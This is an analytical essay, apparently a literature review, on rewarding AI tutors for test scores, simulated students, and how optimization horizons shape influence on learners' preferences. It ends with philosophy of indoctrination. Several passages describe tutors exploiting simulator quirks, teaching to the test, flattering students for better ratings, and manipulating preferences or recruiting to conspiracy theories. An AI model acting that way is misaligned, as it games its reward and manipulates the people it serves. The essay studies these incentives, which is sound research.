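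The student's time is limited, even though an AI tutor has no wage and doesn't get tired, so a message that drills the recipe takes a turn that could have gone to a word problem. Training on the score therefore creates the same competition between the two. A tutor that developers have only prompted is like the teacher on a flat wage. It has good and bad habits from its earlier training and is under no pressure from the score to abandon them.

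Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other ways to direct a worker's effort. An employer can restrict outside activities that compete with the job, such as personal business during working hours. It can also divide the job, putting the easily measured tasks in one position with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. A school could similarly have students practice solving equations with a tutor trained with a reward for their scores, and discuss word problems with a second tutor trained without that reward.

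### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

Glewwe and colleagues report a randomized trial of such a reward. In 1998 a Dutch charity offered a prize program to 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 that had been doing poorly. Teachers won prizes if their school's pupils scored highest or improved most on the district exams. The prizes ranged from bed linen worth $26 to a suit worth $51, or 21% to 43% of a month's salary. To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the charity gave any pupil who missed a multiple-choice paper a score of 15 out of 100, which is less than she could expect from guessing.

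The charity also gave pupils in all 100 schools its own exams, which had no effect on the prizes. By the program's second year, the prize schools differed from the others as follows:

| Outcome | Difference in prize schools |
|---|---|
| Score on the formula for prizes | 0.22 standard deviations higher |
| Pupils who took the district exams | 7 percentage points more |
| Scores on the district exams | 0.14 standard deviations higher |
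| Scores on the charity's exams | Close to zero |
| Teachers present on surprise visits | No clear difference |
| Exam-preparation sessions | 7.4 percentage points more common |

About two-thirds of the improvement on the prize formula came from more pupils taking the exams. Teachers had found the easiest way to improve the result, which was to persuade enrolled pupils to turn up. The rest came from higher marks, some of which reflected exam technique. Preparation sessions taught pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. On the charity's English exam, pupils in prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that required a written answer.

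The trial also shows that teachers' accounts of what they changed can be unreliable. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had assigned more homework because of the program, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere.

These results fit a mild version of the multitask argument. The gains were narrow, but scores on the charity's exams did not fall, as they would have if exam preparation had crowded out other teaching. The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the gains lasted after the prizes stopped. NBER's *Teacher Incentives* (2003), a summary of an early version, says they "evaporated". The later article says the advantage on the prize formula disappeared, but so many pupils had left the sample by then that the data cannot show whether the higher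 district marks lasted.

A program in India had better results. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman found that paying teachers there for higher scores also raised scores on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding, and in subjects that earned no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that Indian teachers may have had different training, or that rewarding teachers for their own results encourages more useful effort than rewarding them for a whole school's average. They also note that some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have helped with those too.

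### Later courses and later lives

A second exam in the same year still can't show whether students are ready for what comes next. In a 2010 article, the economists Scott Carrell and James West studied this at the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires most of them to take the same later courses. They followed more than 10,000 students. Less experienced instructors tended to produce better results in the course they taught, while more experienced and better-qualified instructors produced better results in the courses that followed. Students tended to give higher ratings to instructors who produced better results in the course they taught.

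Carrell and West, who did not observe the lessons, suggest that the less experienced instructors kept closely to the exam material while the others taught more broadly, but other differences between the two groups could explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, an academy that promoted instructors for their students' exam results would have promoted some of the wrong people. A developer who keeps whichever AI tutor's students get the best end-of-course scores could make the same mistake.

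There is also strong evidence that teachers who raise scores do lasting good. In 2014, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff linked the school records of over a million children in a large American city to their adult tax records. They estimated each teacher's "value-added", which is how much higher pupils scored than their earlier scores and backgrounds predicted. Pupils who spent one year with a teacher one standard deviation better on this measure were more likely to go to college and earned about 1.3% more at age 28.

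The economist Jesse Rothstein disputes how much of this the teachers caused. Chetty and colleagues had checked their estimates by looking at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and largely reproduced their results. But he also found that when a teacher with high value-added arrived, the incoming pupils' scores from the previous year tended to be higher, which the new teacher can't have caused. He concluded that value-added partly reflects which pupils a teacher gets, and that the estimated effects on adult life depend heavily on which other factors the analysis controls for. Chetty and colleagues replied that much of the correlation is mechanical, because some of the same test results go into both the teachers' value-added and the pupils' earlier scores.

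Even if Chetty and colleagues are entirely right, their result doesn't justify rewarding scores. Most of the teachers they studied had little to gain from a high value-added rating, so incentives were less likely to distort their pupils' scores. Chetty and colleagues warned that using value-added to judge teachers could encourage teaching to the test and make the measure less informative. Similarly, if a hundred prompted AI tutors were compared, those with the largest learning gains might well be the best teachers, but training one of them to increase its gains wouldn't necessarily make it teach better.

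### When the student is simulated

For most tutors trained by reinforcement learning, the score depends on a simulated student as well as on the questions. If that student has a quirk, the tutor can learn to exploit it. For example, the tutor instructions chosen by Chang and colleagues' system beat the usual ones with simulated students but not with real students.

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois try to solve this by training the simulated student on records of real people. They cover chess, English as a second language and mathematics, with chess the most developed case. Most of the chess records pair a position from a game on the website Lichess with the move the player made. About a fifth also include a tutor's comment on a bad move and the better move the comment points to.

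Training has two stages because a single player provides too little data. First, a small language model trains on 100,000 records pooled from 100 players and learns the mistakes they have in common. Then a copy of that model trains further on 1,000 records from one player to simulate that person.

Yang and colleagues then check how often each simulator picks the move the real player made, and how often it switches from a bad move to the best one after reading a tutor's comment. They compare it with GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model prompted to play the student, and with Maia2, a program that predicts human chess moves but can't read comments:

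| Simulator | Picks the player's own move | Finds the best move after a comment |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2 | 45% | 27% |

StudentSim clearly imitates a chess player's moves better than GPT-5.4, but its prompt included a list of likely moves from Maia2, which GPT-5.4 did not get. In mathematics it did only slightly better, picking the student's own answer from four options 64% of the time, against 61% for GPT-5.4. Since 70.6% of the students' recorded answers were correct, a program that always chose the right answer could have scored higher than both.

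The second column is harder to interpret, because the chess data don't record what any player did after reading a comment. Language models wrote the comments, and a chess engine supplied the "student's" improved move. StudentSim learned what mistakes people make from real players, but it learned how to respond to teaching from examples in which the teaching always works. A real player might misread the comment, ignore it, or play the recommended move without seeing why it is better. Yang and colleagues say their measure is meant to show whether the simulator follows the guidance, and they leave the comparison with real students' reactions to future studies.

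In research that Yang and colleagues review, language models prompted to play weak students solved problems those students couldn't, and made different kinds of errors from real students. Teachers who tried tutoring them found them too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. Training simulators on real mistakes fixes only part of the problem, because a simulated student that almost always accepts a correction is still too attentive.

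### A chess tutor trained against StudentSim

To find out whether the simulator is useful for training, Yang and colleagues used the pooled version to reward a chess tutor. In each round, the tutor sees a position and a real player's bad move, and writes a comment. The simulator reads the comment and chooses a new move, and a chess engine's evaluations show how much better the new move is than the old one. That improvement is measured in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn, and converted into a number q between −1 and 1. An improvement of 500 centipawns gives a q of 0.76. The reward is

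R = q × style × accuracy

The style factor is 1 if a classifier assigns a 100% probability that the comment teaches by asking questions, and falls to 0.14 if that probability is 0. The accuracy factor shrinks when a comment seems to misdescribe the board, for instance by naming a piece that isn't there.

Without the style factor, this reward would favor telling the learner the correction over asking questions. In tests of the individual simulators, comments that explained the mistake and stated the correction led to the best move 99.6% of the time, compared with 76.5% for comments that only asked questions. If the best move earns 0.76 and a failure earns nothing, telling earns 0.76 on average and asking earns 0.58. The style factor reduces the average reward for telling to about 0.10.

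The two factors multiply losses as well as gains, so a comment that makes the student's move worse lowers the tutor's reward less if it also misdescribes the board. EDUARDO's reward avoids this problem by applying its efficiency factor only to gains.

Yang and colleagues compared this tutor with one whose reward used GPT-5.4 as the student, and with the tutor from which both had started. Eight competitive chess players rated the comments without knowing which tutor had written them, producing 74 sets of ratings on 30 positions:

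| Tutor | Comments with no seriously misleading error | Teaching quality (1 to 5) | Suits a student who likes questions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on every measure, but it was also the only one whose reward included the style and accuracy factors, which target two of the three things the players rated. In training, it got more reward for asking questions and less for misdescribing the board. It then scored well for suiting a student who likes questions and made fewer serious errors. On teaching quality, which neither factor targets as directly, its lead was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

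Yang and colleagues argue that the whole advantage comes from the simulator, because both factors rely on its internal workings and OpenAI does not expose those of GPT-5.4. But a developer could have added a separate style classifier and a board-checking program to the GPT-5.4 reward, and the researchers used both kinds of tool to train their own factors. Training a tutor with StudentSim and no extra factors would show how much the more realistic student contributes.

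The raters also judged comments rather than results, and nobody learned chess from any of these tutors. The experiment is decent evidence that its complete reward produces more accurate comments, but it doesn't yet show that a realistic simulator leads to more learning.

### Tests that are harder to teach to

Developers can make a score harder to inflate by using questions that the tutor hasn't seen. The tutor then can't pass on memorized answers, but the student with the add-subtract-divide recipe would still do well on any number of new equations of the same form. New questions therefore have to differ in the features a tutor could exploit, as the Kenyan charity's written-answer questions did. A test for that student might include 5x + 3 = 2x + 9, a word problem, and a worked solution with an error to find. New questions still can't show that the tutor neglected a topic if their writer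 left it out too.

A delayed test detects cramming but is less effective against coaching, since a student may remember a simple recipe more easily than the reason an equation stays true. Delay is also hard to build into training, because a simulated student like EDUARDO's doesn't forget anything between conversations. Developers would have to invent a rule for how it forgets, and a tutor could learn to exploit that rule. Yang and colleagues note that StudentSim does not yet model forgetting.

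Training a tutor with varied simulated students makes it less likely to learn tricks that work on only one of them. Developers can also keep some simulators out of training and test the tutor on them afterward. But variety doesn't help with faults that all the simulators share. StudentSim's 30 simulated chess players make different mistakes, but they all come from the same small language model and the same training in accepting corrections. A better collection would include models from different companies and some simulated students who stay confused after a good explanation. Developers would still need to do the final check with real students.

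An audit test is a second test of the same knowledge in a different form, whose results are never used to calculate the reward. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed "self-monitoring assessments", which would build such a check into the exam. If students gain 0.40 standard deviations on the kind of test used in training and only 0.10 on the audit, most of the first gain hasn't carried over to the audit. As Carey's objection suggests, the developer then has to make sure the audit doesn't simply cover topics the tutor was never meant to teach.

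An audit test also loses its value if developers use it to choose between tutors. Suppose they try twenty equally good versions, and the audit has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations. On average, the version with the highest score will look about 0.09 standard deviations better than it is, by luck alone. If some versions also coach students on the audit's quirks, choosing the highest scorer favors those versions too. After using an audit to choose a tutor, developers need a fresh one to measure how good that tutor is.

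## What a longer horizon lets a tutor do

A developer who worries that a tutor raises only the next day's score can lengthen the optimization horizon by basing the reward on later results, such as a test after a month or, as in the Air Force Academy study, marks in the courses that follow. Returning to the sign rule a week later may then raise the tutor's reward considerably, whereas it would add nothing if the tutor were trained on a single conversation. But a month is also long enough for the tutor to change what the student likes, how much help she expects and how she feels about algebra, and any of those changes might raise the reward too.

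### A model in which the student's judgments change

Standard reinforcement learning has one reward function. The thermostat earns 1 for a room near 70°F, however long the heater has been running. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of functions, R_θ, one for each cognitive state θ (the Greek letter theta) that a person could be in. Their model has five parts:

- the situations outside the person, such as the equation and the messages on the screen
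- the cognitive states she could be in
- the actions open to the AI system
- the probabilities of the next situation and the next cognitive state after each action
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which gives every action in every situation a value

A tutor's message can therefore change both the page and the student who judges it. The model can also use any of her reward functions to evaluate any moment, including moments when she was in a different state. For example, a woman of thirty can be glad of the piano practice she hated at ten, and the model includes both judgments.

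In this notation, a tutor influences the student, compared with doing nothing, if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | tutor) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

where θ₀ is her cognitive state at the start, θ₁ her state one step later, and P the probability of each possible sequence. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences her in this sense. The definition includes side effects. If the drilling that produces the best scores also makes students dislike algebra, a reward for scores creates an incentive for that change, although no part of the reward mentions it.

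The inaction baseline is easier to write in a formula than to identify in a school. If the tutor did nothing, the student might wait for her teacher, ask her brother or open another chatbot, and the tutor's influence differs in each case. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline can be hard to define, and recommend more caution about influence when it is.

### Whose judgment counts

Suppose the student wants answers. On each turn the tutor can tell her the next step, coach her to find it herself, or do nothing. At first she values being told at +2 and being coached at −3. After one turn of coaching, she permanently values being told at 0 and being coached at +4. Telling her the step or doing nothing doesn't change her preferences, and she always values inaction at 0.

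These numbers are invented, and one turn is optimistically fast. At Harvard, students who had just worked through an active physics class still rated it lower than others rated the lecture. But the numbers are enough to show how the best policy depends on whose judgment the reward uses:

| Turns | Telling throughout | Coaching, by her current self | Coaching, by her first self | Coaching, by her final self |
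|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | −9 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | −12 | 16 |

Telling needs only one column because it never changes her, so her first, current and final selves agree about it.

If the reward uses the student's judgment at the time of each turn, the first coached turn scores −3 and each later one scores +4. Coaching overtakes telling at four turns, with a total of 9 against 8. If the reward uses her judgment from before the conversation, coaching never beats telling. If she scores the whole conversation at the end, coaching wins even in a one-turn conversation, because she has been coached by then and gives that turn +4.

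Carroll and colleagues match each of these objectives to existing practice. Recommender systems that add up clicks use something like the current self's preferences. Training that learns a person's preferences and then pursues them over a long conversation resembles using the first self's. RLHF resembles using the final self's when people judge a reply after reading it, since the reply may already have affected them. Likewise, a student who gives a thumbs-up at the end of a lesson is judging it with preferences the lesson may have changed.

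In this example, the student's final self picks the policy that most teachers would choose. But the reward ignores everything she thought beforehand, so a tutor could score just as well by persuading her that hard work is pointless and then having her rate it.

Using her first self can prevent changes that she would have welcomed, even though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot run a kitchen. The person can put onions in pots or carry finished plates to the counter, and comes to like whichever job they do more of. Suppose they start out caring only about plates. A robot that pursues this first preference would block them from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case they came to like it. A robot that pursues their current satisfaction would block the plates until they took up onions. Each dish needs three onions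 and only one plate, so a person who likes onions can be satisfied more often.

A tutor that served her first self might also keep a student away from any problem that could make her enjoy working things out. Serving her first self doesn't rule out influence, either. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

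Their other objectives mostly favor telling her the answer here. One is based on the selves she would have had without the tutor. If the tutor does nothing, she still wants answers, so this objective favors telling. The rule that forbids any change in her cognitive state also favors telling, as does a horizon of one turn. A developer could instead declare one self correct, but would then have to defend the choice between the student who wants answers and the one who wants coaching.

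### More kinds of influence, more reward from it, and costs that come into view

According to Carroll and colleagues, lengthening the horizon has three effects. The first is that more kinds of influence become possible. If a change takes ten turns to bring about, a tutor trained on five-turn episodes can't complete it during training, so training can't reward it. This applies to teaching a difficult concept as much as to manipulating what someone wants.

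A longer horizon also makes influence worthwhile more often. Changing someone usually lowers reward at first, as coaching does in the table, and a long horizon leaves more time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for the current-self objective in any finite case with two cognitive states, predictable effects and no way back after the change. If the best average reward per turn is higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

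In the example, those averages are 4 for coaching and 2 for telling. Suppose the student hated her first coached turn and valued it at −1,000. Coaching would still have the higher total reward from the 503rd turn on, when the totals would be 1,008 and 1,006. Her first reaction can only delay coaching's lead, but a discount factor can prevent it by shrinking the later rewards. With the original −3 and a conversation that never ends, coaching has the higher discounted total only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.71.

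Finally, a longer horizon lets a tutor account for delayed harm. Clickbait gets the next click but makes people distrust the site, so a system that counts only the next click favors it. Counting the following weeks as well may lead the system to avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot that gave answers looked helpful during practice, and the harm appeared only on the exam.

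These effects can work against each other, so neither a short nor a long horizon is safe in general. With a longer horizon, a recommender might give up clickbait but then learn to make people addicted. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Changing the person gives a reward of -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while inaction gives 1 per step. A tutor that turned algebra into a game might produce this pattern, with the student confused at first, then enthusiastic, then bored.

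A tutor's horizon can be much shorter than its course. A tutor that looks three turns ahead, and plans again after every turn, would tell the student answers all year, because telling scores higher each time, 6 to 5. A system that chooses one step at a time can also have a long horizon. In 2016, YouTube chose videos individually, but picked those it predicted would lengthen the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps deploying such a system and retraining it on the results, the system approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, provided its predictions are accurate. If a tutoring company picked each message by its predicted effect on the end-of-term exam, and retrained the tutor every term, the tutor would have a horizon of about a term.

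### Making no self worse off

Because influence may be the whole point of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, Carroll and colleagues look for an objective that permits some of it. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Formally, for every cognitive state θ that she could reach,

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction

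They then keep only the efficient policies among those that pass. They drop a policy if another passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

Over four turns, the student's two selves rate the policies as follows:

| Policy | Before coaching | After coaching | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four turns of telling | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Three of telling, one of coaching | 3 | 4 | Yes |
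| Two of each | −2 | 8 | No |
| Four turns of coaching | −12 | 16 | No |

The rule permits a tutor that only tells and forbids one that only coaches. It also permits one turn of coaching with three turns of telling, because the telling compensates the student who wants answers for the coaching. Neither permitted policy eliminates the other, since each self prefers a different one.

Now suppose the student who wants answers also wanted, from the start, to end up able to solve equations by herself, and that she values this at 20. She gets there only with four turns of coaching. Her original self now rates constant coaching at −12 + 20 = 8, and her coached self rates it at 16 even if mastery adds nothing for that self. This added preference reverses the earlier result. Constant coaching now passes, and it eliminates constant telling, which her original self also rates at 8 but her coached self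 rates at 0.

The developer has to know that fact and put it in the right part of the model. The reward functions can assign value to situations, but not directly to a change in the student's cognitive state. In the model, a student can want to be able to solve equations if the developer counts that ability as part of the situation. A student who says "I wish I liked maths" has a preference about her own preferences, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge their model doesn't explicitly represent.

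Every self she could become can also veto what the tutor does, including selves that only manipulation would produce. If the tutor were capable of turning her into someone who valued coaching at −100, even one coached turn would fail. A more persuasive tutor could therefore have more selves to satisfy and be allowed to do less. The result also depends on the baseline. If her alternative were a study group that her original self valued at 3 a turn, four turns of telling would fail too, because that self would value them at 8 and four turns of the study group at 12.

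Carroll and colleagues see this conservatism as the rule's main weakness, since in many cases only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on governing how people's preferences change as they deal with AI systems, makes the criticism more sharply, arguing that requiring approval from every possible self makes alignment trivial without further assumptions about how to evaluate a change of preferences. "Trivial" is too strong for some cases. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career. Taylor's case is easy because no self objects, but a tutor usually meets a student who is tired, wants to finish her homework, and does object.

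### The same numbers in a conspiracy theory

The numbers in the first table could also describe a chatbot that recruits a man to a conspiracy theory instead of coaching him. He values ordinary conversation at +2 a turn and attempts to recruit him at −3. After the first attempt succeeds, he values further recruiting at +4 and ordinary conversation at 0. If each turn is scored by his preferences at the time, recruiting has the higher total from the fourth turn on, when it leads 9 to 8. It leads from the first turn if every turn is scored by his final preferences.

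Most people would want the tutor to coach and the chatbot to stop, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The final-self objective permits both, and the first-self objective forbids both. The requirement that no self be worse off also rules out both constant coaching and constant recruiting, so it protects the man but denies the student that coaching.

Carroll and colleagues make this argument with their own pair of examples. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them constantly if he became a believer. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise, but would want the nudges once she had some energy. Both start by valuing inaction at +10 and the influence at −100, and end by valuing inaction at −100 and the influence at +100. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical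 structure alone may not identify the right behavior. They also don't assume that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone.

One could reply that the numbers match only because the descriptions leave out what matters. The student wanted to master equations, and including that wish in the description made coaching acceptable. The man presumably had no wish to end up a believer, so a fuller description would distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues answer that developers can't realistically collect everything relevant, and that methods for learning preferences also pick up moods, biases and false beliefs. Better methods might weaken this practical objection.

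The longer description can match too, which is a harder problem. The man may have badly wanted to find out who really runs the world, and valued that at 20. After four turns he believes he knows. If the developer takes his word for it, recruiting passes as easily as coaching did, even though the student can solve equations and the man has learned something false. Somebody has to check the algebra and the conspiracy theory against the facts, because a record of what each person values can't show that difference.

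### A test score as a fixed yardstick

When a tutor is rewarded for a test score, its reward doesn't depend on how any of the student's selves judges the conversation. The model doesn't cover this case directly, but we can use its terms to describe what such a reward changes.

A tutor rewarded for a student's satisfaction can earn more by teaching better or by making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues give an extreme example of making someone easier to please. In one state, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the other, she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both states. Yet if the reward is the sum of the ratings she gives at each of four steps, inaction earns 5 × 4 = 20, while influencing her on the first three steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. Influence earns more because it makes her rate both options higher.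 A tutor could do much the same by flattering a student so that she gives more generous ratings.

A fixed test removes that incentive. If she solves seven equations out of ten, the tutor gets the reward for seven, whether she enjoyed the lessons or found them tedious. The formula for the score does not include θ, so raising her opinion of the tutor increases the reward only if it also helps her solve equations.

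The tutor still has an incentive to change her, as a good tutor must. Her knowledge is part of her cognitive state, so if she couldn't have reached the best score without the tutor, every optimal policy influences her. But the reward also favors any other change that raises the score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that patient coaching takes her from 0.40 to 0.70, while coaching plus regular warnings that she will fail the year takes her to 0.75, because she practises more out of fear. The second policy gets a higher reward. If both took her to 0.70, they would get the same reward, even though she would look forward to algebra under the first policy and dread it under the second.

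The learner's test score also depends partly on her attitudes, because she has to try on the day. A tutor can therefore gain by making her care more about marks. There may be little time to do this in a single conversation, but a year gives the tutor plenty, and it benefits again at every test.

A fixed test can also measure the wrong thing. The chatbot that recruits people could earn its reward from the man's score on a quiz about the conspiracy theory's doctrines. That score wouldn't depend on his satisfaction, just as the algebra score doesn't depend on the student's, yet it would reward recruiting directly. The algebra test is a better reward because its answers are correct and solving equations is worth learning.

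### How EDUARDO's tutor lost independent work

A tutor that teaches well eventually has less to do. It guides the student through the first few equations, offers a hint on the next few, and then asks her to do some alone. Teachers call this gradual withdrawal of support "fading."

Macina and colleagues found that, after training, the share of the largest EDUARDO model's moves that assigned independent work fell to 0.0%. They explain that such work benefits students over several problems, while each training episode covered only one. This happened even though the tutor was instructed during training to aim for the student to be able to solve a similar problem alone afterwards.

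Some invented figures show how the horizon could cause this. Suppose guiding the student throughout a problem produces a gain of 0.5. Stepping back produces only 0.3 on that problem, but she learns to manage by herself, which adds 0.15 to her gain on each later one. Guiding produces the larger total over one problem (0.5 to 0.3) and over two (1.0 to 0.95). Over three, stepping back on the first problem and guiding on the other two produces 0.3 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.6, while always guiding produces 1.5. With these figures, training on single problems would favor guiding, because it counts only the gain on the current problem.

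The horizon may not fully explain why independent work disappeared. Macina and colleagues describe the reward as neutral towards affirming the student, and the share of affirmations barely changed, from 1.7% to 2.0%. If the reward had also been neutral towards independent work, its share might have stayed about the same too, so its disappearance suggests that assigning it lowered the tutor's reward. The tutor could send at most 11 messages per conversation, and using one to send the student off alone left one fewer for drawing out her reasoning. The correctness gate may have lowered the reward further, because it fails a conversation that ends with a student's mistake uncorrected, and a weak student working alone makes more mistakes. Training the same tutor on episodes of three or four problems would show how much the horizon contributes.

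Data on human tutors often have the same gap. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed how tutors' support develops during a conversation, but its data had no student identifiers, so the researchers couldn't follow students from one problem to the next to study fading. A tutor trained to imitate conversations recorded this way would have no example of a teacher gradually withdrawing help from the same student across problems.

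The result is also relevant to whether short horizons are the cautious choice. A tutor with a short horizon lacks the time to deliberately make a student dependent, but it also gets no reward for making her independent. If it never leaves her to work alone, she may become dependent even though the tutor has no incentive to make her so. She could solve every equation with the tutor for a year and never practice starting one by herself.

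### Rewarding retention and the will to continue

Some researchers have begun to design rewards that cover a longer period. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) criticizes tutoring systems that keep moving students on to new material while the students forget the old. Its tutor balances new modules against review, and its estimate of long-term reward includes the probability that the learner stays engaged. The paper reports good results for retention and engagement.

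Both additions address real weaknesses. A student gains little from learning the sign rule in March if they forget it by June, and a student who quits in April misses the later lessons. But rewarding engagement makes the reward depend on the student's preferences again.

A simple version of such a reward, which is not the paper's own formula, shows how. Let each session be worth 1 in learning, and let p be the probability that the student comes back after each session. The expected total is

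1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)

This has the same form as the discounted sum with γ, except that the tutor can change p. If p is 0.9, the total is 10. If the tutor makes its sessions half as useful but so pleasant that p rises to 0.99, the total becomes 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The student does learn more in the end, over an expected 100 sessions instead of 10, but the tutor has earned its reward mainly by making her want to come back. If she would otherwise have learned equally well from her teacher, most of that gain isn't real, because the formula leaves out anything she learns after she stops using the tutor.

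Testing every student at the end of the year, including those who had left, would remove this assumption. A student who left because she no longer needed help would then count as a success. But like any exam score, the result would come too late to train a tutor message by message.

Existing trials also provide little evidence of how a tutor affects people over such a period. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited studies of tutors built on language models. They found many evaluations of how well the tutors taught, far less evidence that people learned more, and least of all on transfer and delayed retention, the outcomes a tutor would be rewarded for over a longer horizon.

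## Teaching and indoctrination

If a tutor teaches a student something true but leaves her unable to question it, philosophers of education would worry that it has indoctrinated her. Huttunen (2016), in *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination*, describes indoctrination as getting ideas into a student's mind by bypassing her free and critical deliberation. A chatbot that recruits a man to a conspiracy theory probably indoctrinates him by anyone's definition, while a good algebra lesson doesn't indoctrinate. For the cases in between, philosophers have argued since the 1960s over four criteria: the teacher's intention, the content, the method, and the resulting state of mind.

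### Four criteria

Ivan Snook, a philosopher from New Zealand, argued that indoctrination depends on the teacher's intention. By his definition, a person indoctrinates if he teaches with the intention that his pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. John White, in England, similarly held that an indoctrinator tries to give someone an unshakable belief.

Antony Flew thought that content mattered too. He took indoctrination to mean implanting firm belief in doctrines that are false or that nobody knows to be true, so a teacher couldn't indoctrinate a child with the multiplication table. Snook's 1972 collection, *Concepts of indoctrination*, includes Flew's "Indoctrination and doctrines" and White's "Indoctrination without doctrines?". White's question is fair, since a person can hold any belief unshakeably, including a true one.

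Under the method criterion, a teacher indoctrinates if she instils beliefs without regard for argument or evidence, for example by drill, pressure or appeal to authority alone. Carreon (2023), in *A method-based corruptionist account of indoctrination*, defends a version that requires no particular intention or outcome. The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in November 2025, when it held that religious education in schools amounts to indoctrination if it is not objective, critical and pluralistic.

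The outcome criterion concerns how the pupil holds the belief afterwards. John Kleinig argued that the other three criteria depend on it. According to *Indoctrination and other pedagogical faults*, he thought that anyone who explains what is wrong with a certain method, content or intention ends up citing its result, a belief "no longer open to full rational assessment".

The criteria give different verdicts on ordinary lessons:

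| Lesson | Intention | Content | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled times tables | Usually acceptable | Acceptable | Indoctrination | Depends on whether counting could still correct the pupil |
| Evolution, taught on the teacher's authority | Usually acceptable | Acceptable | Indoctrination | Depends on whether the pupil could later weigh the evidence |
| Patriotic history, taught by a sincere patriot | Acceptable | Indoctrination where the claims are doubtful | Indoctrination if she leaves out contrary evidence | Depends on whether the pupil can consider criticism of the country |
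| "Do not hit people", taught to a small child | Often indoctrination | Depends on whether anyone can know a moral rule to be true | Indoctrination | Depends on whether the child can later discuss cases such as self-defence |

The sincere patriot is a serious problem for the intention criterion. She believes that the evidence supports her and doesn't want her pupils to ignore it, yet they may leave her class unable to consider criticism of their country. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, argues that indoctrination doesn't require intention, and that the debate had neglected what the learner experiences. The criterion is even less useful for an AI tutor, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything, and its developers may intend only that students get better at algebra.

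The content criterion gives sensible results for times tables and evolution. But a history course could consist entirely of true statements and still mislead by what it omits, and a pupil could believe in evolution in the same way her neighbour believes in astrology. The method criterion has the opposite fault of classing too much teaching as indoctrination. Few adults could defend most of what they know about chemistry, yet hardly anyone thinks their teachers indoctrinated them. The method criterion is more practical in one respect, because a judge can apply it to a transcript without meeting the student.

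Under the outcome criterion, whether a lesson counts as teaching or indoctrination depends on its effect on the pupil. The same lesson could leave one pupil able to question what she has learned and another unable to. This makes the criterion hard to use for a school board deciding which books to forbid, but it suits research on tutors, which examines what has happened to the student.

### Closed minds and careless ones

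Philosophers who accept the outcome criterion disagree about which outcome is bad. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued in 2009 that it is closed-mindedness. On their account, a person is closed-minded about a belief if she can't or won't give due regard to reasons for a contrary belief because she is too emotionally attached to her own. The belief has become part of who she is, and evidence against it threatens her. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College page, they argue that it is wrong for a teacher to produce this state because people should govern their own intellectual lives, and a teacher who exploits her greater power takes that control from them.

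Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, replies that closed-mindedness is a symptom of something more basic, a "non-evidential style of belief". People with an evidential style look for reasons and base their beliefs on them, which an indoctrinated person doesn't do, whether because of emotional attachment or some other cause. Both sides agree that indoctrination comes in degrees and that people can recover from it.

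Callan and Arena object that gullible and lazy people also believe things without evidence, even though they aren't closed-minded. They think teaching that makes someone gullible is bad teaching but not indoctrination. Siegel accepts that gullibility and laziness are different vices from closed-mindedness, but thinks the objection assumes the conclusion it is meant to support.

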